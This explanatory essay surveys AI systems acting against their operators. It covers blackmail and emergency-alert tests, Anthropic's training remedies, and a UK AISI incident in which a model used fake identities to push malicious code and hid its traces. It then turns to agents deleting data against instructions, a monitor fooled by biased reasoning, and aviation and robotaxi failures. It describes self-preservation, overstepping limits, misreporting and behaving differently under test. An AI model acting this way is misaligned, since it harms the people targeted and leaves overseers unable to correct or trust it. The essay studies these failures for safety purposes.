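In June 2025, Anthropic published tests of 16 models from several companies. The law professor Peter Salib described them for the website Lawfare in *AI Might Let You Die to Save Itself* (Salib, 2025). Each model handled email for an invented company, and in many versions of the test it had a harmless goal, such as promoting American industry. The emails showed that an executive called Kyle planned to shut the model down and replace it, and that he was having an affair. Most of the time, the leading models threatened to expose the affair unless he cancelled the shutdown. The blackmail rate ranged from 79% to 96% across five of these models, each from a different company.

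A more contrived test put the model in charge of the company's emergency alerts. Kyle was stuck in a server room that was running out of oxygen, and the model could cancel the automatic call for help. On average, the models cancelled it in about 60% of runs. DeepSeek-R1 did so in 94%, while Claude Sonnet 3.7 never did. Thorstad complained that nothing serious was at stake in Palisade's shutdown experiment. In this test a man's life was at stake, but the man was fictional, and one death is still far short of the catastrophes Thorstad has in mind.

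Under the instrumental argument, a model has little reason to resist being replaced if its successor will pursue the same goal. But Claude Opus 4 resorted to blackmail even when Kyle promised that the new system would have the same priorities. It wrote that his promise "cannot be verified". In another test, a goal conflict was enough for some models to leak confidential plans, without any threat to their survival. The employer had adopted a policy that conflicted with the model's goal, and an apparent competitor asked for the plans. The researchers made clear that the model would not be punished or replaced for refusing. Claude Sonnet 3.7 leaked the plans in 4% of runs and GPT-4o in 6%, but GPT-4.1 and Google's Gemini models did so in 99% or 100%.

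In control runs without a threat, no model blackmailed anyone, and the only leak came from one model in one run out of a hundred. Random error is therefore an unlikely explanation, because it would have appeared in the control runs too.

The rates are much less useful for predicting what models will do at work, because the scenarios ruled out most of the alternatives. In some versions, the emails showed that other employees had already tried and failed to change Kyle's mind. Salib accepts that many models would otherwise have tried persuasion first. The models were left to either accept the shutdown or harm somebody, and the tests didn't measure how often they would face that choice at work. If it came up in one job in a million, a model that chose blackmail 96% of the time would blackmail someone in only about one job in a million.

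Salib replies that companies replace AI models all the time. That is true, but they rarely do so when the old model has evidence of an affair and nobody else to appeal to. His worry is still reasonable, because the models always had a harmless option, such as simply letting the call through in the emergency.

### Why Anthropic blames gaps in training

In *Teaching Claude Why* (May 2026), Anthropic researchers Kutasov, Jermyn and colleagues considered three possible causes of the blackmail by Claude 4, the generation of models that included Claude Opus 4. The safety training might have encouraged it by mistake, or training for other skills might have caused it as a side effect. The safety training also might not have covered situations like this one, so that the model fell back on what it had learned earlier from ordinary text.

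The researchers now think the last of these was largely responsible. Almost all of Claude 4's safety training consisted of conversations in which the model had no tools. This had worked well enough for a chatbot, but it did not teach an agent with an email account how to handle a secret it discovered. In the scenario, an AI that is about to be wiped at five o'clock learns of an affair. The researchers suggest that the model treated this scenario as the start of a thriller and acted as an AI in such a story would. They think it learned how such AIs behave mostly from science fiction.

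In a related test, Claude Sonnet 4 had an opportunity to sabotage cancer research. It misbehaved less when the AI in the scenario was named Claude than when it had a randomly chosen name, though the rate was still quite high under the name Claude. This is some evidence for the researchers' conclusion that safety training had associated good behaviour with a character called Claude, and that the model behaved worse when it played a different character.

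They also tried to rule out the other two causes. They gave several versions of a smaller model more safety training by trial and error, with rewards for good behaviour. All the versions improved, including one that had received no special preparation. If that kind of training had been teaching models to blackmail people, more of it should have made them worse. But the researchers used only training aimed at preventing harm, so the experiment provides little evidence about whether training for other skills, such as programming, had bad side effects.

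### Teaching the right answer and teaching the reason

Kutasov and colleagues tried the obvious remedy, which was to train the model on situations like those in the tests. They generated thousands of scenarios in which an AI with a strong goal could reach it by unethical means, and trained Claude Sonnet 4 on about 10,000 responses in which the AI did not use them. The model's average rate of misbehaviour fell only from 22% to 15% on tests for blackmail, sabotaging research and framing someone for a crime.

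They then produced new examples by giving the model extra instructions while it wrote its responses, for example to be open about its reasoning and leave final decisions to people. They removed these instructions before training on the responses. The AI in the new examples behaved no better than before, but it was more likely to explain why the unethical option was wrong. Training on the best set of these examples reduced misbehaviour to about 3%, and training on nearly three times as much of this material reduced it to about 1%.

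About 3 million tokens of a very different kind of example worked as well as 85 million tokens of scenarios that resembled the tests. In the new kind, a user faces the dilemma and the AI gives advice. In one that the researchers picked at random, a fictional security engineer at an electricity company wants to let automatic defences disrupt more of the grid without human approval, because attacks move faster than his staff can respond. Claude declines to choose a new limit and suggests letting the system take small, reversible steps by itself while a person approves anything that could cause a serious power cut. The quality of the answers mattered a great deal. Misbehaviour rose to 19% when the researchers left out the step in which Claude revised each answer to fit Anthropic's constitution for it.

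They also trained models on documents about the constitution and on stories in which an AI behaves well. None of the stories was about blackmail, and many described ordinary difficult conversations. Training on a large collection of this material reduced the blackmail rate from 65% to 19%. This doesn't show that the method is weaker than the scenarios with reasons, because the 65% covers blackmail alone, while the 22% is an average over three tests. In a further experiment, the improvement lasted through later training by trial and error.

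Kutasov and colleagues warn that training a model on scenarios like those in a test can hide misbehaviour without fixing it. Claude Sonnet 4.5's blackmail rate fell almost to zero after such training. But in situations very different from the training scenarios, it misbehaved far more often than Claude Opus 4.5, which had not been trained on those scenarios. A company that looked only at the blackmail test would have wrongly concluded that Sonnet 4.5's problem was fixed.

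These experiments bear on the dispute between Thornley and Thorstad over how far training carries over to new cases. The lessons carried over much better when the examples included reasons than when they showed only the right behaviour. For a safety-critical system, this counts against the common repair of taking one situation where a model failed and training the model on it until the failure disappears.

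Claude Opus 4.5 scored 0% on the blackmail tests, but the researchers say this does not guarantee that it is safe in other situations. They may also have partly fitted their methods to the tests, even without copying the scenarios, because they tried many sets of training data and preferred those that lowered the scores. They also checked a broader set of behaviours, on which the model trained on advice performed best overall. Newer models may have been trained on descriptions of the blackmail test, so the researchers ran most of their experiments on older models, which had finished their initial training before Anthropic described the test publicly.

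### Whether science fiction is to blame

The evidence that safety training had gaps is stronger than the evidence that fiction filled them. The name experiment suggests that models behave better as Claude, but it does not show where the worse behaviour comes from. The success of the stories does not show this either, since a remedy can work without reversing the original cause. Advice about users' dilemmas worked at least as well, though it contained no stories about AI.

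In the first story experiment, Kutasov and colleagues compared a model trained on 14 million tokens of stories with one without this training. They did not report on a model trained on the same amount of fiction without any AI in it, so the benefit might have come from training on stories about thoughtful characters of any kind. They say they do not know which features of the stories matter.

The models could have learned the same behaviour from other kinds of text, such as accounts of real blackmail or the non-fiction in which Omohundro and Bostrom argued that an AI would resist being switched off. The reasoning that Kutasov and colleagues quote from a typical blackmail run is closer to Omohundro's argument about a chess robot than to a thriller. The model's goal is to serve American interests, and its reasoning includes the line "my decommissioning would end my ability to do so". It might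 have learned this argument from essays or worked it out independently. A better experiment would train two models from the beginning on the same text, but leave stories about hostile machines out of one model's training data.

In 2025 Andon Labs, a company that tests AI agents, put language models in control of a robot vacuum cleaner. During one run, the battery was low and the robot could not dock with its charger. The model, Claude Sonnet 3.5, filled its log with mock-dramatic messages, including HAL's line "I'm afraid I can't do that, Dave". The log shows that a model can connect its own situation with the film, but it is poor evidence of refusal, because the robot was trying to dock and failing. It also doesn't show that the film influenced the robot's actions.

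The cause of the behaviour matters mainly to developers, who could change a model's training data if the cause is fiction. It would matter less to Kyle, because the email would contain the same threat even if the model were imitating a thriller.

### A test that reached real people

In July 2026, the UK AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body that tests advanced models, was comparing how well seven models could attack computer networks. The models had to find a protected piece of data in a simulated network. AISI's *Incident Report* lists 19 occasions, in 10 of 122 runs, when a model took unauthorised action against real people or organisations on the internet. Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5 was responsible for 17, and OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol for the other two.

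In the worst case, Mythos 5 submitted malicious code to a real open-source software project. It used several false identities it had created online to pressure the project's volunteer maintainer. When someone publicly questioned the code, the model edited its earlier activity to look harmless. The maintainer rejected the code, and AISI has found no evidence that anyone was harmed. Bot Mutiny's *Claude Mythos 5 Fake Identities in UK AISI Test* (2026) quotes Anthropic calling the conduct "a severe form of dishonesty".

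Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of the UK AISI cybertesting incident* (2026) says that Mythos 5 went beyond the test in nine of 43 runs (21%). This is not a good estimate of how often it would do so in normal use, because AISI had deliberately given it internet access and switched off the filters that normally block cyberattacks. The runs also influenced one another. One agent left public messages offering to work with others, and later agents found and used accounts it had left.

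AISI concludes that the model did all this to complete its task. In some runs, a mistake in the instructions led it to believe it could not succeed within the rules of the exercise. This does not fully explain its behavior, since in other runs it went beyond the exercise even though it had what it needed to solve the task properly. The instructions neither called for deceiving people nor prohibited it. AISI had not thought a prohibition necessary for a model with safety training.

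Mythos 5 therefore broke no explicit order. Its instructions were to find the data, with no mention of leaving strangers alone, and it pursued that task without regard for limits that most people would take for granted. Brookings saw this danger in HAL, a machine that serves its mission too well. Unlike in the blackmail tests, no researcher had arranged the situation so that harming someone was the only way forward, and the model found the project and its maintainer by itself.

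AISI's general security system flagged the unusual traffic, and staff stopped the runs within an hour of the alert. In Scientific American's *AI agents went rogue again*, Ciaran Martin, the founding head of the UK's National Cyber Security Centre, compares this with other recent incidents and says the common failure was a lack of monitoring: "You just don't test without monitoring." AISI admits that the margin was narrow in several cases and depended on people being alert. The maintainer had time to examine the code before accepting it, but somebody working beside a moving machine might not have that time.

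### Whether the model thought its targets were real

In its written reasoning, Mythos 5 called the people it was targeting "personas", as if they were characters in the exercise. If it really believed this, the attack looks more like an accident, similar to the crash near Cali, where the flight computer followed an instruction correctly but steered towards the wrong beacon.

*Investigating alignment failures in AISI's incident* (UK AISI, 2026) treats the attack partly as a failure of alignment, meaning that the model did not reliably act as intended or respect its limits. The institute's researchers replayed the situation in simulations, where nobody could get hurt. *Alignment Investigation of Mythos 5's behaviour* (Järviniemi, Souly and colleagues, 2026) also describes a broader test of 100 simulated scenarios, each with a security task and a chance to attack uninvolved outsiders. The paper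 reports that Mythos 5 often decided that its targets were simulated and gave reasons that did not support this. It also frequently attacked in situations where, if the researchers asked it directly, it said that an attack would harm real people.

A simple misunderstanding is a poor explanation for attacks of that second kind. One weakness of the replays is that they really were simulations, so a model that believed its targets were simulated was right, even if its reasons were bad. Järviniemi and colleagues still advise testers to treat harmful behaviour as important evidence of misalignment when the model's reasoning mentions a simulation.

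In four earlier incidents, the instructions for a security exercise told a Claude model that it had no internet access, but a setup error had connected it to the real internet. In one, Mythos 5 published malicious software in a public library of programs. Fifteen computer systems installed it, and the model used login details from one of them to get into a security company's database.

Anthropic reran Mythos 5 from various points in the record of that incident and changed the evidence available to it. With clearer evidence that the internet was real, the model acknowledged possible harm more often but acted in much the same way. It stopped only when the evidence was unambiguous. Separate copies of Mythos 5 given the same computer output without the rest of the record were much more likely to recognise a real system. Anthropic concludes that the model's reasoning was biased towards whatever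 let it continue with its task. The company at first treated the incidents as closer to operational failures, but now says it relied too heavily on the model's stated beliefs.

Another model, Claude Opus 4.7, recognised that its target was a real company but wrongly assumed that the company was part of the exercise because it had the same name as the fictional target. When the researchers added clues that nobody had authorised the attack, the model attacked much less often. Clearer information would have helped with Opus 4.7 but would have done little to stop Mythos 5. Similarly, in the shutdown tests, GPT-5 obeyed once it had a clear instruction, while Grok 4 often did not.

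Biased reasoning can also mislead the systems that monitor a model. Anthropic tested a monitor that reads a model's reasoning after the event and found it would have missed the Mythos 5 incident, because the reasoning led it to conclude that nothing was real. Anthropic's newer monitors, which can block actions as they happen, reliably caught this kind of behaviour.

### Results for newer models

When Anthropic rebuilt the exercise as a simulation, Mythos 5 did something severely harmful in roughly 80% of runs. Two newer models, Claude Opus 5 and Claude Mythos 5.1, did so in roughly 30%. Anthropic thinks changes to its training may explain part of the improvement, since adding more safety exercises reduced biased reasoning in a separate test. UK AISI also found that newer Claude models attacked less often, but they more often said they were being tested. XenoSpectrum's *Anthropic's Claude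 Mythos 5 Used Fake Accounts to Push Malicious Code* (2026) reports that the two organisations disagree about whether the improvement comes from better training or from the models' awareness of being tested.

Models can behave better or worse when they think they are being tested. In the 2025 blackmail tests, models behaved better when they suspected the scenario was fake. In Anthropic's simulation, the newer models did harm only after stating that their surroundings were simulated. Both results would make sense if the models were doing what they thought the testers wanted, since a blackmail scenario looks like a test of ethics and a hacking exercise looks like a test of hacking. A model that reasons this way is dangerous if it mistakes a real hospital or power station for an exercise.

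Newer models are not always safer. In September 2026, UK AISI reported that OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra made unauthorised attacks of this kind in simulations more often than the company's earlier models.

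## Documented failures outside the laboratory

The AISI incident began as a test, but machines in ordinary use have killed people, and official investigators have examined some of those accidents in detail. Four questions help compare such cases: did the system refuse an order, did it override its operator, what caused the failure, and could a person take over in time?

### Aircraft that pushed their own noses down

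Aviation has the longest record of computers overriding people. In the two cases below, engineers wrote all of the software's rules and used no machine learning.

On 7 October 2008, Qantas flight 72, an Airbus A330 carrying 315 people from Singapore to Perth, was cruising at 37,000 feet when its nose suddenly dropped. The Australian Transport Safety Bureau's final report, published in 2011, traced the dive to one of three units that supply the flight computers with data such as speed and altitude. The unit had begun to send brief false readings of the angle of attack, the angle at which the wing meets the air. If that angle becomes too large, the wing stops producing enough lift, so the computers responded to the false readings by lowering the nose.

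Airbus had expected occasional false readings and built a filter for them. When a reading jumped, the filter replaced it with an earlier value for 1.2 seconds. If a second false reading was present when the 1.2 seconds ended, it could pass through the filter. That happened on flight 72, and the computers pushed the nose down to prevent a stall that was not happening. The captain pulled back on his control stick and at first felt no response. The aircraft lost 650 feet before it responded. A smaller dive followed less than three minutes later. At least 110 passengers and nine crew members were hurt, many of them because they were not wearing seat belts.

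The bureau knew of no other dive from this cause in more than 28 million flight hours by aircraft of the same design. The computers overrode the pilot for only a few seconds. He took over too late to prevent the injuries, but he saved the aircraft and landed safely at an airfield in Western Australia.

Pilots of two Boeing 737 MAX aircraft struggled against their flight software before crashing. Lion Air flight 610 crashed off Indonesia on 29 October 2018, and Ethiopian Airlines flight 302 crashed near Addis Ababa on 10 March 2019, killing 346 people in total. Boeing had added a program called MCAS, which moved part of the tail to push the nose down when the angle of attack seemed too large. The aircraft had two sensors for this angle, but MCAS used only one at a time.

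On the Lion Air aircraft, the sensor read about 21 degrees too high. According to the 2019 report by Indonesia's National Transportation Safety Committee, MCAS pushed the nose down and the captain raised it again with a switch on his control column. MCAS could push the nose down again five seconds after he released the switch. He countered it more than 20 times before handing the controls to the first officer, who corrected less strongly. The aircraft then dived into the sea.

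The same aircraft had developed the same fault on its previous flight. That crew had an extra pilot in the cockpit, switched off the motor that MCAS was using and flew on to Jakarta. So people could take over if they worked out what was wrong. Boeing had left MCAS out of the pilots' manual and assumed a crew would respond correctly within about three seconds.

The Ethiopian pilots had more information, because Boeing had issued guidance after the first crash. They switched off the motor, but by then the aircraft was flying too fast for them to move the tail by hand. They switched the motor back on, and MCAS pushed the nose down again. Ethiopian investigators blamed MCAS in their final report of 2022. American investigators agreed that it was a cause but thought the Ethiopians had paid too little attention to how the crew handled the aircraft's speed.

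MCAS is the closest recorded case to a machine opposing its operators with fatal results. It was a short set of rules with no representation of the pilots or of being switched off, so Thornley's theorems do not apply to it. Boeing's revised version compares both angle-of-attack sensors, activates only once each time the angle rises, and cannot push the nose down harder than a pilot can pull it up. These changes do not depend on pilots diagnosing the problem faster.

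### Driverless cars in closed freeway lanes

Modern driverless cars do learn from data, and the best-documented recent failures involve Waymo, the robotaxi company that belongs to Google's parent, Alphabet. It began to offer rides on freeways in November 2025, according to Parks, in *Why Did Waymo Pull Its Robotaxis Off Highways?*

Five months later, Waymo's cars started driving into roadworks. NHTSA's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 26E035* (2026), which Waymo had to file with the US road safety regulator, gives the sequence of events. One car in Phoenix drove past ramp closure signs into a planned construction zone on 11 April, and five more did so on 19 April. Waymo restricted freeway driving until it had made some changes to its operations. On 18 May, seven cars in the San Francisco Bay Area drove between cones into lanes where construction was under way. Waymo restricted freeway driving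 again the next day, and on 8 June it decided to recall the software in 3,871 vehicles.

Waymo says its software failed to recognise the construction zone, gave too much priority to avoiding other hazards on the freeway, or both. The Phoenix cars did not recognise the signs. Waymo's explanation does not make clear how many of the seven Bay Area cars had detected the roadworks and drove in anyway.

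A car may enter a closed lane because it misses a sign, which is an ordinary perception error. It may also do so because of a modest goal conflict, in which it must avoid traffic hazards and stay out of closed lanes but prioritizes the wrong goal when it cannot easily do both. Better cameras would not fix that conflict. Waymo had a similar problem with floods. NHTSA's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 26E026* (2026) covers cars that might detect a flooded lane on faster roads and slow down but not stop.

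Seven entries in one day also look more like a consistent error than a random one. All the cars run much the same software, so a situation that one car handles badly is likely to trip up the next. Hägele and colleagues call this kind of error bias, and sending a second robotaxi would not guard against it. But one good update can correct the whole fleet overnight, which nobody can do with human drivers.

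### A passenger without a brake

A Waymo carrying Elliot Slade and his fiancée reached a construction zone on Highway 101 in May. According to Slade's account in *Trapped in a haywire Waymo* (Johns, 2026), the car first tried to merge into other lanes, then went through the cones and sped up. A highway patrol car chased it, and Slade recalls shouts of "Stop Waymo". Tangermann, in *Waymo Pulled Its Cars From the Freeway After One Fled Police*, relays an interview in which Slade said the car sped along for about 20 seconds. It eventually pulled over, and a Waymo representative asked over the speaker whether he wanted to continue the journey.

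Headlines described the car as fleeing the police, but neither account contains evidence that it had recognised that police were ordering it to stop, so the incident is a poor example of refusal. It is also unclear whether Slade tried to stop the car himself. Waymo passengers cannot brake, but they can request a stop with the "Pull Over" control. InsideEVs' *The Passenger With 0 Survival Instinct Refusing To Stop The Car* explains that the system then chooses where to stop. On a closed freeway lane, the safest place the software can find may be some way ahead.

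Waymo's staff may not be able to do much when a car malfunctions. Fortune (2025) interviewed a man whose Waymo drove in circles. A support agent spoke to him through the car's speakers but could do little to make it stop. Waymo's June fix included more remote assistance for cars that enter a freeway construction zone, which suggests the company also thought its staff had needed more power to help.

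Leaving the decision to the software can be reasonable, since a frightened passenger might stop a car in fast traffic, but software can also choose the wrong way to stop. In October 2023, a driverless Cruise car ran over a woman in San Francisco after a human driver had knocked her into its path. The car stopped, then tried to pull over and dragged her about 20 feet. Engineers hired by Cruise found that the software had mistaken the accident for a collision with the side of the car. Cruise had designed the car to pull over after such a collision, and nobody was inside to prevent it.

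### The return to the freeway and California's ban

Waymo began sending out corrected software on 16 June and began resuming freeway driving on 25 June. With the update, its cars would recognise construction zones better, give them higher priority and slow down if they seemed to be in one. On 29 July, Waymo announced the return of public freeway rides, starting in Phoenix (Engadget, *Waymos are starting to run on freeways again*).

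The fix did not prevent further incidents. *Waymo Issues Two Important Safety Recalls On The Same Day* (Rivers, 2026) reports eight more in closed lanes between 1 October and 6 November, and another three on 9 November. In one of them, on 5 November, three cars entered roadworks on Highway 101 near Burlingame. The next day, on Interstate 280, a Waymo tried to get past highway patrol cars that were holding back traffic. *Waymo Is Banned From California Freeways After A Series Of Incidents* (Potter, 2026) describes footage of an officer swerving in front of the car to slow it down.

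California's Department of Motor Vehicles barred Waymo's driverless cars from the state's freeways on 11 November, calling them "an imminent hazard to public safety". The department stressed that the cars had entered construction zones again after earlier restrictions and corrections, according to ABC News' *Waymo driverless cars barred from California freeways following series of troubling incidents* (2026). The state has set no date for their return, and Waymo must first provide evidence that they can safely detect and respond to roadworks and emergency vehicles. Waymo then also stopped driverless freeway rides in its other markets, though it still tests on freeways with a trained specialist at the wheel.

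On 19 November, Waymo filed two more recalls, covering 4,488 vehicles according to Rivers, apparently the whole fleet. One concerns closed freeway lanes, and at the end of the month Waymo's only remedy was to keep its cars off freeways. The other concerns police officers directing traffic by hand. Claims Journal's *Waymo Recalls Self-Driving Cars Over Closed Freeway Lanes, Manual Traffic Control* (2026) reports that a Waymo followed an officer's directions until something briefly obstructed the officer, and a collision followed. Waymo had finished updating the software for this problem on 6 November.

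Of the Waymo cases, that collision comes closest to disobedience, but the car seems to have lost track of the order rather than rejected it. A human driver who had stopped for a police officer would usually keep waiting when a van passed between them. NHTSA's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 25E084* (2025) describes a similar weakness around school buses, in which cars had stopped or were stopping for a bus with flashing red lights but set off again before the lights went out.

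The engineer Phil Koopman, who writes about the safety of automated vehicles, had warned in the summer that Waymo kept relying on repairs that failed. In *A Third Strike for Waymo on Failed Quick Fixes*, he argues that the company kept driving after fixes it thought had solved its problems with floods, school buses and roadworks, and that more incidents followed in each case. He doubts that a company can keep cars out of danger by tracking every hazard on a map, because "the world has a way of catching you by surprise".

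Events in the autumn strengthened his case. The June remedy was a full software update, not just a temporary restriction, yet the cars still entered closed lanes. Claims Journal reports that most of the school bus violations now under investigation also came after Waymo said it had fixed the problem. His suggestion that recalls came only after bad publicity is weaker. He concedes that correlation isn't causation, and Waymo restricted freeway driving the day after the seven entries in May. The company's decision to let its cars keep using freeways in early November is harder to defend, since there had already been eight such incidents in about five weeks when three more cars entered closed lanes.

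### The crash record

Waymo's cars also have a good record on city streets. By Waymo's own analysis, they had driven 271.3 million miles without a human driver by the end of June 2026. Over that distance, they had 82% fewer injury crashes than human drivers would have had (0.67 per million miles compared with 3.77) and 95% fewer crashes with serious injuries.

Waymo chose the method for its own figures, but the Insurance Institute for Highway Safety (IIHS), a research body that insurers fund, also found fewer crashes. IIHS's *Waymo’s driverless cars crash less often than people* (2026) covers about 50 million driverless miles from 2021 to 2024. It reports 81% fewer injury crashes and 68% fewer crashes of the sort that people would normally report to the police. IIHS had to rely on Waymo for the mileage. Results varied by city, from 76% fewer reportable crashes in Phoenix to 4% more in Austin,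 where the sample was small.

These figures are consistent with California's decision because they cover different roads and different events. Waymo compares its cars with people driving on surface streets, not freeways, and the IIHS study ended before Waymo offered freeway rides to the public. Crash counts also exclude a car that speeds through a construction zone without hitting anybody. Waymo reports no collisions or injuries from the 11 closed-lane incidents in the autumn, so none of them would appear in its crash statistics, even though some of those lanes had workers and machinery in them.

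Federal investigators are examining a Waymo that struck a child near a primary school in Santa Monica in January 2026. Still, someone travelling across town has good reason to choose a Waymo over an average human driver. Statisticians and safety engineers should judge how many miles it takes to prove that such a car is safe.

### Software agents that deleted data

Software agents have so far done more damage to records than to people. In July 2025, the investor Jason Lemkin was building an application with an AI coding agent from the company Replit. He had told the agent to make no more changes without his permission, but it ran a command that erased his live database, which held records of about 1,200 executives and nearly as many companies. The agent then told him that he could not restore the data, but he tried and succeeded.

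When Lemkin asked for an explanation, the agent wrote that it had "panicked". A language model can write this even if nothing like panic caused the command, so the explanation deserves little weight. The damage was possible because the agent could alter live data and the only safeguard was an instruction in the conversation. Replit's chief executive, Amjad Masad, called the deletion unacceptable. He announced that the company would automatically separate test databases from live ones, and that it was working on a mode in which the agent could plan but not change anything. Both measures would help regardless of why the agent issued the command.

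A smaller incident in February 2026 better illustrates the difficulty of stopping an agent. Summer Yue, who works on AI alignment at Meta, asked an agent called OpenClaw to go through her email and suggest what to delete, but to do nothing until she approved. By her own account on X, this had worked for weeks on a small test inbox. Her real inbox was much larger, so the agent had to compress its record of the conversation and lost her instruction to wait. It began deleting messages. She told it to stop from her phone, but it continued, and she had to run to the computer where it was working to shut it down.

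This is almost exactly the failure that *The Horizon Gap* describes, though it looked like defiance to Yue. The missing instruction explains why the deletions started, but not why they continued after she objected. The agent may not have processed her messages in time, or it may have given them too little weight; it isn't clear from her posts which. She could still shut the agent off, but only from another room. Neither she nor Lemkin was hurt, but if an agent running a ventilator had failed this way, there would have been no time to try a backup or cross a room.

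### Medical devices

Hospitals already use many devices with AI functions, and the US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) collects reports of possible malfunctions. *Artificial intelligence related safety issues associated with FDA medical device reports* (Handley et al., 2024) reviewed 429 such reports about devices that use machine learning. It classified 108 of the events as possibly related to the machine learning, and another 148 reports had too little information to tell.

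*As AI enters the operating room* (Reuters, 2026) examined the TruDi Navigation System, which shows surgeons where their instruments are inside a patient's head during sinus operations. Its maker added AI to it in 2021. Before that, the FDA had received reports of seven malfunctions and one injury. Afterwards it received at least 100 reports of malfunctions and other adverse events, and at least ten people were injured. According to the reports, the system gave surgeons the wrong position for their instruments in some operations. Two patients who had strokes have sued.

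The current manufacturer, Integra LifeSciences, denies any causal link and says the reports show only that surgeons were using the system when something went wrong. This is a fair objection to the totals, which might have risen because more surgeons used TruDi or because reporting improved. But it does not rebut the individual allegations, which courts will have to examine using better evidence than these reports.

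If the allegations are true, TruDi gave the surgeon false information without refusing a command or taking control. The surgeon held the instrument throughout and could have stopped at any moment, but had no reason to while the screen showed a safe position. The Lion Air crew also had their hands on the controls. People can take over only after noticing that something is wrong, which is difficult when a machine gives them false information, even if it obeys every command.

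### The drone that killed its operator in a story

Unlike these cases, one widely repeated story describes something that never took place. At a Royal Aeronautical Society conference in London in May 2023, Colonel Tucker Hamilton, then head of AI test and operations for the US Air Force, described a simulated drone that had to destroy anti-aircraft missiles, with a human operator making the final decision on each strike. In his account, the drone earned points for destroying missiles, so it killed the operator for sometimes refusing permission. After its trainers penalised that, it destroyed the communication tower the operator used to give it orders.

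The society published a summary, and news outlets around the world reported that an AI drone had killed its operator in a simulation. The Air Force denied running any such simulation. Hamilton then told the society that he "mis-spoke" and had been describing a "thought experiment" from outside the military. He added that the Air Force would not need to run the experiment to realise that the outcome was plausible.

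Hamilton's drone scenario is a thought experiment that illustrates Omohundro's argument about the chess robot and Soares and colleagues' doubts about penalties well, but it provides no evidence because its author decided what the drone would do. The drones that cut their communication links in the Brookings commentary on HAL closely resemble Hamilton's, and they should not count as a second observation unless it is known who ran the simulation.

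### Has a refusal ever injured anyone?

Nobody appears to have documented a case in which an AI model understood a legitimate order, refused it and so caused physical harm. None of the accidents above qualifies, and Emil Michael's missile defence example is hypothetical.

The closest documented cases to an AI system refusing an instruction involve driverless cars that stood still. In August 2023, the San Francisco Fire Department reported that two stationary Cruise cars had delayed an ambulance carrying a man who had been hit by a vehicle and later died. Cruise disputed this, saying its cars had left the ambulance room to pass. Even by the fire department's account, the cars were stuck and had not refused an instruction. Mission Local describes a San Francisco police officer who shouted "No! You stay!" at a Waymo that had nearly rolled over a fire hose in February 2023. He wanted the car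 to stop moving, whereas Michael fears a machine that will not act.

Lawsuits over chatbots mostly allege that the chatbot was too compliant. The parents of Adam Raine, a 16-year-old who died by suicide in April 2025, accuse OpenAI of letting ChatGPT help him plan his death. OpenAI disputes this. If the parents are right, a firmer refusal might have protected him.

The lack of recorded cases is only moderate evidence that refusals are harmless, because harm from a refusal would be easy to miss. If a model declines to answer a nurse's question about a dose and the patient deteriorates, the doctors will record the illness as the cause. Nobody has to report the refusal, and the nurse may not think of it again. Language models have also had little control over equipment that people's lives depend on, so they have had few opportunities to refuse an urgent order.

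### What incident databases count

Public databases of AI incidents have the same blind spot, since they mostly collect press reports. The AI Incident Database, for example, gathers articles about Waymo's June recall. The total depends on whether one counts the articles, the single recall, or the 13 cars that entered closed lanes that spring. Robots also attract reporters, as Dennett suspected in the Kawasaki case.

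Database labels also need careful reading. *Waymo Recalls Nearly 4,000 Robotaxis Over AI Navigation Flaw in U.S* is an entry in a database that the Organisation for Economic Co-operation and Development (OECD) runs with the help of AI. The entry classifies the harm as "Physical (injury)" but mentions no injuries. Its AI-generated explanation is that harm or a risk of harm had occurred or was imminent. That is a reasonable basis for recording the recall, but counting the entries with this label would not give the number of injuries.

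Compulsory reporting avoids some of these problems but creates others. US companies must report crashes of their automated vehicles to the federal regulator, and for years this included trivial ones, such as a car scraping its underside while entering a car park. The IIHS researchers reviewed 736 crashes on public roads in which the automation was engaged and judged that people would have reported only 22% of them to the police. Their paper, *Rise of the machines*, calls its method of reading each description by hand "unsustainable" as fleets grow. Companies also don't have to report how far their cars drive, and only Waymo has volunteered its driverless mileage, so outsiders can't calculate crash rates for the other companies.

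So these databases are good for finding out that a kind of failure exists and poor for finding out how common it is. That is enough to compare the main cases by their causes:

| Case | Refused an order? | Overrode its operator? | Cause | Could a person take over in time? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qantas flight 72, 2008 | No | Yes, for a few seconds | False readings that passed a software filter | In time to save the aircraft, but not to prevent injuries |
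| Boeing 737 MAX, 2018 and 2019 | No | Yes, repeatedly | Software that trusted one faulty sensor | One crew did, two did not |
| Cruise, San Francisco, 2023 | No | No operator on board | Software misread the collision | No |
| Waymo in closed lanes, 2026 | No | No operator on board | Closures missed or given too little priority | Slade's account describes no means of stopping the car at once |
| Waymo and the police roadblock, 2026 | No sign that it recognised one | It tried to pass the police | Not established | Yes, an officer blocked it with his car |
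| Waymo and the officer's hand signals | No, it followed the officer at first | No operator on board | Officer briefly obstructed | No, a collision followed |
| Replit, 2025 | No, but it broke a standing instruction | Yes | Agent could alter live data; reason for the command unclear | No, but the owner restored the data |
| OpenClaw, 2026 | Unclear | Yes | Instruction lost in compression | Only after it had deleted some messages |
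| TruDi, from 2021 | No | No | Disputed | Only if the surgeon noticed the error |

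## How safety engineers estimate failure before a system is used

Engineers in aviation, railways and nuclear power have a procedure for deciding whether to install a system before it has an accident record. Little of it depends on knowing the system's intentions. The engineers define the conditions in which the system will work, search for ways it could cause harm, and set a limit on how often each can happen. They then gather evidence that the system stays within those limits, set out an argument that others can check, and monitor the system in use.

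### Where the system will work and what counts as failure

The operating domain is the range of conditions for which a system is designed and approved. For a robotaxi, it includes road types, speeds and weather. Waymo shrank its cars' operating domain when it took them off freeways. Restricting the domain removes a hazard immediately, without repairing the software.

Pan, Hong and Xie (2026) explain in *Reliability Engineering for AI Systems* that, for an AI system, the conditions also include the people who will use it, the inputs they will give it and the other software it relies on. In Clarke's sequel, officials take HAL out of its operating domain in this sense when they order it to keep a secret. Nobody seems to have asked how the order might affect HAL, which also controlled the ship's doors.

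Engineers must also define failure. Pan and colleagues count it as reliable behaviour when a system notices a gap in its reasoning and either declines to answer or passes the matter to a person. That makes sense for software that drafts reports, but it would be a poor rule for a system controlling the only door through which someone can get back to breathable air.

### A hazard analysis of the pod bay door

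A hazard analysis is a systematic search for the ways a system could cause harm, done before the system is used. One method, System-Theoretic Process Analysis (STPA), grew out of Leveson's work on accidents in which no part fails. She and the engineer John Thomas set it out in the *STPA Handbook* (2018). Thomas (2020) summarises its four steps in *STPA Introduction*, and the example of HAL's door is simple enough to work through all four.

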